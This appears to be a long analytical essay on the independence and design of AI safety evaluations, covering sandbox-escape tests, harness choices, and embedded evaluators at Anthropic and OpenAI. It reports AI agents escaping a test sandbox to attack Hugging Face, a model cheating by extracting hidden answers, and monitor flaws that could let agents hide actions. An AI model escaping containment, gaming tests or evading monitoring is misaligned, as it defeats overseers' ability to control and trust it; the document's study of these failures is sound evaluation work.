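Anthropic made every decision in the staged escape of Mythos Preview, while the companies whose models were tested in SandboxEscapeBench had no say in how that test was run. In the other tests, labs and outside parties split the decisions, and readers who see an outside party credited with one part may not realize who controlled the rest.

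OpenAI's ExploitGym runs are the clearest example. Academics wrote the tasks, which gives some assurance that OpenAI didn't choose problems to suit its models, but none about containment. In the original *ExploitGym* experiments, the researchers sent each agent's network traffic through a proxy that blocked all outside addresses except those needed for routine package downloads and a few tools for building browser software. OpenAI ran the same tasks in its own research environment, with its own package server. The benchmark's designers had no control over that server and could not have vouched for it.

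The academics were not entirely separate from the developers either. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's co-authors, and the companies helped run some of the experiments. The paper discloses this, and the academics kept control of the design and method. They could not have tested the models with the safety filters off without the companies' help.

### Choices that change the result

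A tester can change a score substantially without changing the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that measures how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and published both results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out.

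The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the settings match. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, far above its best result with the standard harness.

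OpenAI had raised the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of its history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products.

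Both kinds of score are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's tools. Readers go wrong when they compare a score from one with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used scores from different harnesses. It says that The Next Web's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

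An agent that forgets its reasoning after every command would probably be worse at an escape that takes many steps, so outside testers who use a neutral harness could make a model look safer than it is when its developer runs it.

Rules for scoring can matter even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

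METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counts cheating, and METR considers none of them robust.

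METR judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, it had to base this judgment partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

Several smaller choices affect the results in *ExploitGym*. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off, but the default filters blocked all of its attempts. The scoring rule also affects the comparison between companies. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a lead of 16. After the judges removed runs that hadn't used the intended flaw, the totals were 157 and 120, and the lead grew to 37.

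The two models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and Anthropic helped to run its experiments. Only a Claude model judged its successes, while most of the other models had two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and people settled disagreements. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts on 58 runs, the OpenAI judge agreed with the experts every time. The Claude judge's only mistakes were to accept two of the 28 runs it should have rejected, both of them attacks on the wrong flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

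The time limit may have mattered more. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. The researchers then extended the limit from two hours to six, but only for two Anthropic models, because of the cost. Mythos Preview solved more tasks with the extra time, but it is unknown whether GPT-5.5 would have done so too. Readers therefore need to know who ran each model, and for how long, before using the totals to rank the models, though none of this suggests favouritism.

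The same caution applies to developers' self-reported scores. Willison lists OpenAI's ExploitGym figures as 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for Sol. The academics had measured 13% for GPT-5.5, but in a different environment and possibly with different limits, so the increase doesn't measure progress alone.

### The developers' case for running their own tests

OpenAI's main argument is that testing that starts at release comes too late. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that it tests models before release to decide which safeguards they need. OpenAI was never going to release the model behind most of the July attack, so if its staff had not tested it, perhaps nobody would have.

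Most tests don't require a model's weights, which developers also have good reason to keep to themselves, since anyone with a copy could run the model without restrictions. METR tested Sol over an online connection to OpenAI's computers, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual guardrails. Developers have a stronger case for secrecy when the test is of the sandbox itself, because an outsider examining their real defences has to see the network layout, the shared services and the monitoring, and those details would be valuable to an attacker.

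Testing in-house is also faster. Staff who find a gap in their own sandbox can close it that day, without first negotiating a contract or a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic found its first possible incidents on the day it began searching its old runs, when an outside investigator would probably still have been arranging access.

The ARC-AGI-3 episode supports the claim that developers know their systems best. OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained Sol to keep its reasoning, so they recognised that the harness was holding it back. On safety, METR similarly warns that future models may learn to hide misbehaviour from a developer's monitors, and that outsiders cannot check for this in an ordinary test before release because checking "requires deep access to internal systems".

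These are good reasons for developers to test their models early and often, but weaker reasons for them to control every other decision as well. Developers can also share some of the necessary knowledge with outside testers, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

### How a developer's interests can affect a test

A developer earns more if customers believe that its model is both capable and safe, so it benefits from a high score for breaking software, which suggests skill, and from a low rate of unauthorised attacks, which reassures customers. This interest can matter even when the results are true, because a developer can check the results it dislikes more closely than the ones it likes.

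OpenAI wrote that it was "puzzled" by Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. Its staff responded reasonably by reading through the model's attempts, finding two causes in the harness and publishing a correction. A surprisingly low escape rate might also come from a fault in the test, such as a broken tool or a harness that discarded the agent's plans. But that result would look like good news, so staff with a deadline would have little reason to investigate it, and the record can become biased even if they are honest.

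Selection adds to the problem. Suppose a developer has five containment tests of different designs, and a model has a 30% chance of a clean result on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one clean result is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A developer that ran all five and publicised only its best result would therefore have a reassuring result to announce 83% of the time, even though the model fails most of the tests. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with Astra, since its system card included AISI's unfavourable findings. However, OpenAI's launch announcement featured its own, more favourable test.

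The conflict is greater when the people who built a sandbox also certify it. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI states that tests such as ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". The text below it describes the research environment from which agents had reached the internet in May, before the July tests began. OpenAI's engineers knew the design best, but knowing what a network rule is supposed to do can make it harder to notice what it actually allows.

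### Errors that honest staff share

If OpenAI had handed its tests to people with no stake in the company, it would have removed the financial bias, but the package server would still have been a way out of the sandbox. Bias is an error that favours somebody's interest, whereas a common-cause error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once and may benefit nobody.

Anthropic's tests contained an error of this kind, a false statement that the models were offline, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular stood to gain from it. Anthropic was responsible for the prompt and Irregular for the environment, and someone who checked only one of them would have found nothing wrong.

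Both companies also had a chance to notice the mistake later. Anthropic admitted that it and its partner could each have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly (Defense One, 2026). A second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers assume the network is closed, because each is then likely to mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect. Suppose each of two checks misses a fault with probability p. If the checks are completely independent, both miss it with probability p². Now suppose that a share β of each check's misses comes from a cause that affects both, such as a false belief about the network. The chance that both miss the fault becomes approximately

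βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each check misses 10% of faults (p = 0.1) and the misses have no shared cause, two checks will both miss 1% of faults. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause (β = 0.2), both will miss 0.02 + 0.0064, or about 2.6%. A third check of the same kind reduces this only to about 2.05%, and no number of further checks can bring it below 2%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured β for tests of AI agents, but they show why adding a different kind of check can be better than adding another reader of the same transcripts. For example, an automatic probe that tries to contact an outside address from within the sandbox doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the network.

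AI models that review other models are another possible shared cause of error. Anthropic used Claude to search Claude's transcripts, and METR relied on OpenAI's Sol to read the transcripts of an attack in which Sol had taken part. A model that tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour in its own reasoning may also overlook it in another copy's. METR had no financial reason to excuse Sol, but its independence from OpenAI could not correct for anything Sol tended to overlook.

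Using judges from competing developers is a partial remedy. The two judges in *ExploitGym* agreed on 294 of the 313 runs that both assessed, and a person reviewed the other 19, which a single judge would have decided alone.

### Whether an outside contractor helps

A developer might hire a specialist to reduce both bias and shared errors. Irregular had no model of its own to promote and employed people who build hacking exercises for a living. But its customers were the companies whose models it tested, and it waited for them to comment publicly before publishing its own account.

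AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter on this kind of conflict, signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. It concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, but its conditions are just as useful for judging contractors. The signatories say that developers should not own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings. They do not object to an ordinary fee. But an evaluator that depends on fees still has a reason to please its customers, which is presumably why the signatories also ask for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

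A contractor can also spread errors. When four developers use the same contractor instead of building their own exercises, one mistake can affect all four, as happened with Irregular. The Next Web describes this as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". However, a contractor that discovers a fault can warn all its customers at once, as Irregular did in late July, about six months after the earliest known incident.

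Evaluators without paying customers avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but they can still make technical mistakes. AISI is a public body, and its agents attacked real people over an internet connection that it had deliberately opened. Refusing fees also doesn't guarantee control over publication. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In its separate evaluation of Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

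Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test. This rule helps protect a particular result from personal conflicts of interest, but evaluators also have interests as organisations. Apollo Research recommends outside assessments of training runs and intends to carry out such assessments itself. Its argument for them may well be right, but readers should weigh it as they would a developer's argument for testing its own models.

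### Proposals for scoring sandboxes

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review, aims to let outsiders measure the strength of a sandbox so that they depend less on its builder's description. The chief executive of Coder describes the taxonomy in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. His company sells software for running the environments in which developers and AI agents work, so he has a commercial interest in persuading readers that sandbox quality is the real issue.

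The taxonomy divides containment into seven layers: isolation from the host, limits on computing resources, access to files, access to networks, handling of credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

| Score | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A convention that the agent's programs can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the agent can't bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure |
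| 3 | The operating system's kernel, irreversibly once applied |
| 4 | The structure of the environment: the protected thing isn't there at all |

A sandbox with no network device, for instance, would score 4 for network access. The scores also feed into fixed rules, such as counting a sandbox as protected against data theft only if it scores at least 2 for files, networks and credentials.

Coder's chief executive tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped, using public disclosures, but mostly could not. OpenAI had called it "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and he found nothing about limits on files or computing resources. He estimated scores of 2 for networks and 0 or 1 for credentials, and concluded that he could not mark data theft as addressed because information was missing. By his estimates, the environment would fail whatever its score for files,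 because his rule for data theft requires at least 2 for credentials.

The network boundary was the one that failed, even though its score of 2 was enough to pass the rule. This points to a weakness in the method, because the scores describe the kind of barrier a sandbox has, and even a strong kind can contain a flaw. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machine that held their sandbox.

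Scoring layer by layer can also hide shared faults. The taxonomy advises operators to combine products and take the highest score at each layer, which works only if no single failure weakens several layers. OpenAI's package server weakened both the network and credential layers, but an operator could get good marks for each layer separately and not notice that both depended on one machine.

The taxonomy's designers have scored 26 products, but they inferred nearly all the published scores from the sellers' documentation. For now, most of the scores therefore reflect the sellers' own accounts in a standard format. The designers also supply a program that can check some of the claims from inside a running sandbox. This program is potentially more valuable than the scores because a buyer or an outside evaluator can run it without trusting either the seller or the designers.

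Coder's chief executive also found two gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials. The logging score depends on whether records are complete and tamper-resistant, but not on how quickly an alert reaches a person.

### Records that survive a mistake

Other proposals would make the damage traceable when a test environment is wrong. A columnist for SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, wants a dated record of each test run, identifying the harness version, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and the stored evidence, and showing whether other customers shared the environment.

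The columnist would then add two duties to the contract. An evaluator that finds a serious fault would have to notify every customer whose runs used the faulty configuration, even if the fault appeared in someone else's test. A customer could also ask the evaluator to search its past runs for that configuration. The proposal favors buyers of AI tests, and evaluators would bear most of the cost of keeping the records.

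Such records would have helped Anthropic, whose first search missed the January incident. With a reliable entry for network access in each record, staff could have listed the affected runs in minutes. But the entry would have to come from a measurement rather than the test's specification.

The columnist accepts Irregular's account that the incidents its customers disclosed had a single cause, but Anthropic's description contradicts that account. Run records could settle such a dispute by showing whether the same configuration caused each incident. The columnist also warns that "independence alone does not create assurance" and thinks it is more realistic to demand traceability than an evaluator that never fails.

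According to The Decoder, METR proposes that developers keep similar, systematic records of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious incidents in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work or at least reviewing it. METR is an obvious candidate for that role and so has an interest in the proposal, but because it refuses payment for such assessments, it stands to gain access and influence more than income.

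Reporting duties should apply to every kind of evaluator. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), notes that developers, government agencies, outside firms and academics have different interests, and proposes disclosure principles that would cover them all. An evaluator following that approach could publish its answers to the six questions in the table above with its results. In Irregular's exercises, those answers would have shown before the first run that one company was writing the prompt and another was configuring the network.

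## Outside evaluators inside the labs: access, redaction and pay

In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, into its offices to study how its agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers interpreted the evidence and wrote their own conclusions, but OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the records and could remove confidential material before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer. What the public learns from those evaluators will depend on similar terms for access and redaction.

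### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood originally had two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to answer them and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted gaps in the data. OpenAI invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

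The extra visits let the researchers correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, was a stage of a project. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to the agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended on 31 July, they might have published the mistake. They could return only because OpenAI invited them.

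The investigation covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes.

METR and Redwood could therefore check what the agents did and why. They confirmed from the agents' own records that hundreds of agents had worked together and knowingly gone outside their task. They could not confirm OpenAI's explanation of how the package server failed in June or judge why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, and they did not assess whether the new sandbox would hold. OpenAI is still the main source on these three questions, which matter most for containment.

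METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. But OpenAI used their findings in writing it, and both its report and theirs relied on OpenAI's records. Agreement between the two reports about the agents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

#### More text than people could read

Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, so the researchers had to give most of the reading to AI agents.

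Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine concludes that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, and METR's report acknowledges this, but more days on site would not have solved the problem, because even a team of 30 would have needed a year to read everything.

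METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use, or roughly $300 for each transcript. OpenAI also raised its usual limits on how fast the researchers could send requests. This help didn't depend on the findings, but without it the researchers could have analysed far less in the time they had.

#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it had agreed in advance that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The two organizations negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the redactions. According to a statement on the front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

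The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. To protect intellectual property, the company also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and half of one agent's name. These changes don't seem to have hidden an embarrassing finding, but they mean that readers often have to rely on the researchers' summary of what an agent was thinking.

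These terms were better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval before publication. But in addition to its redactions, OpenAI gave comments on the August report, and the researchers changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

The researchers admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main claims and conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests that they softened a central finding, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more strongly worded. Refusing a fee did not remove this pressure, because an evaluator that relies on invitations can still lose access.

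### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in a less publicised exercise from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for agents in Codex to get past security restrictions and act with all the user's permissions.

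This exercise was closer to a test of containment than the investigation of the Hugging Face attack was. OpenAI had said in August that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That claim depends on the monitor being able to observe what the agents are doing. The vulnerabilities show that the system did not guarantee this as of 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise. In October, METR argued that developers should protect such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

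The public knows little else about the results. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The front-page statement in the August report gives readers the researchers' opinion of what is missing, but readers of the monitoring summary have no such assurance.

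OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private, because they could help an agent or a human attacker avoid detection. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this when they published the summary on 22 October. A second visit to check the repairs would have revealed nothing to attackers, and it would have been a sensible precaution after the failed repair of the package server in July.

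### What evaluators asked for

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Over the next five weeks, several evaluators published views on what such a promise should include.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September. Besides the limits on payment and ownership, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports, be able to speak directly to the company's board, and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. They want each developer to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. They also want evaluators to have the same access for their work as senior employees who assess similar risks, including access to systems, data and offices,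 and private conversations with staff.

The letter permits redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The exception for intellectual property could let a developer remove a good deal while still following the letter's wording. A source told Reuters that companies and evaluators often disagree about intellectual property, because information that a company regards as a trade secret can also be evidence about a model's risks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

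On 29 September 2026, Apollo Research argued for wider access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, saying that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Some risks arise before release, and many others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing the finished model doesn't show whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs or how staff respond to an alarm.

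Under its own rules, Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented.

OpenAI published its own preferences for safety assessments on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company listed four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow, one of which would give it time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay for a flaw that others could exploit. It makes less sense for a finding about a past decision, such as letting a test continue after an alert, because there is nothing to patch.

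METR published a proposal on 14 October, a day before Anthropic announced its terms. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR wanted roughly the same access to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models as an employee studying the same question would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

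### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest, to review one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September.

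OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are the most detailed, and they came with a long explanation from Apollo.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic and the terms at OpenAI with the conditions in the Forum's letter.

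| | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
| Staff interviews | Private, candid conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can speak to staff OpenAI has approved, and assessors can ask for others |
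| Code and infrastructure | Same as senior staff doing comparable work | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk teams, but not model architecture | Selected code, data, model versions and monitoring records |
| Internal messages | Same relevant systems as senior staff | Not among the reported exclusions | No access to internal Slack, according to a critic |
| Redaction | Through a time-limited process, to protect a short list of interests | In narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR can object in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
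| Publication | Evaluators have full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Funding | No payment that depends on findings; support that outlasts criticism | METR's own money | METR takes no fee; OpenAI provides tools and computing power for Apollo and Transluce |

#### Scope

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's models and on the company's incidents and practices. If a test environment fails, METR could therefore examine how staff configured it and how they responded. The investigation at OpenAI in August excluded both subjects.

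OpenAI has divided its programme into narrower questions, and Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months studying whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. If all six work full time, they will have nearly 30 times as many working days as the three researchers had on site in August.

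METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to look for. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of monitoring, but had not settled its scope as of November.

Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would examine how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour during training.

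The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission because staff decisions gave the agents their second chance in July.

#### Staff and their messages

At Anthropic, METR's team has desks in the office, company computers and access to internal tools. Staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Casual conversations with staff may reveal problems nobody has written down, which an evaluator given only a fixed list of documents would miss.

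Apollo's team at OpenAI can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee worried about management might not want to tell Apollo if OpenAI has to be involved.

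Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. There is a reasonable case for this rule because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a published error could be unfair to the company.

If this arrangement had been in place in June, and an engineer had told Apollo that colleagues were dismissing an alert about the package server, Apollo might have found the alert in the monitoring records. But the reasons for dismissing it would probably have been in staff messages, which the evaluators cannot read. Apollo could have published the alert, but not why staff dismissed it, unless OpenAI chose to confirm the engineer's account. Each restriction alone is defensible, but together they make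 it hard for evaluators to report on how staff make decisions.

#### Code, data and infrastructure

Anthropic does not give METR access to customers' data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of its models. It worries that architectural details could leak, since METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. It says it will generally try to share them after an internal review when the question justifies it. Withholding the architecture should matter little for a study of containment, which depends much more on networks, credentials and logs than on the model's design.

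OpenAI gives its assessors the material they need to answer their question. For Apollo, this includes relevant code, training data, records of some training processes and intermediate model versions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can still withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't judge the importance of a document it has never seen, so it has to trust OpenAI to apply this rule honestly.

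AI developers have good reason to fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a digital key that gave access to public models. To guard against leaks, Anthropic binds the embedded team by contract and separates it from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets without hiding them from the evaluators, but it also means that the team's colleagues cannot check its findings.

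#### Redaction and publication

Reuters had reported earlier in October that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then became more open in negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. Anthropic can now require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information.

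This right to object discourages unjustified redactions, though it does not force Anthropic to restore anything. METR has also criticised the company publicly before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. The review did not find that the risk was high, but its criticism of Anthropic's argument is better evidence of independence than a promise in a contract.

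These terms apply only to METR for now. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level, including SecureBio, need approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will be able to publish without approval and will have the same right as METR to challenge redactions. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Apollo will publish one report about training and another about tests, internal use and detection. It can reach an unfavourable conclusion and say which questions it could not answer. But OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may see a conclusion without enough information to check it. They would then depend on Apollo's reputation, much as readers of a system card depend on the developer's.

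Transluce is more restricted, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's alignment tests would miss the same problem in a similar model, it might be able to tell OpenAI but not the public.

#### Who pays

METR is paying for its own work at Anthropic and accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Such ties deserve disclosure, since people can favour a company without being paid by it. But METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence that it doesn't automatically side with Anthropic.

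Accenture's position is more difficult because Anthropic will fund its work directly. Accenture also earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, so it benefits from good relations with AI developers. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes red-team exercises, alignment assessments and safeguard tests led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business.

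The Forum's signatories would rule out an evaluator with other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's own criteria include financial independence, according to Clubic. A large firm like Accenture may be able to absorb the loss of one client, but the managers of a programme worth $1 billion would have strong reasons to keep it. Anthropic defends the arrangement as urgent and says that a shared fund or governments should provide the money in the long term. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic but could spread its mistakes among them, as happened with Irregular.

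Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like a supplier's than an auditor's. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire will use its commercial software to help them improve the models. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that helps correct a model during training will later have an interest in finding that the correction worked.

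### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Several researchers accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She asked readers to imagine working at a company where they could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and couldn't use Slack.

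Some of the critics had worked on the problem inside OpenAI, which had recently dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

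The former employees may resent their dismissal, but unlike most other critics, they saw the negotiations. According to thezvi, they were apparently dismissed for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, its remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, so formal permission to speak may not be enough.

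Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and that it gave the four organisations very different amounts of time and access. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Its description of the terms agrees with Apollo's and NPR's accounts, so the lawsuit is not a good reason to dismiss the criticism.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing the relevant safety claims.

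OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard, and the Forum's signatories also want the conditions standardised. But AEF-1, a written standard for evaluators, already existed, and its early users included METR, Transluce and SecureBio. METR and the Forum had published their requests, and Anthropic had been giving METR wider access for a month. OpenAI could have adopted similar terms for at least one assessor.

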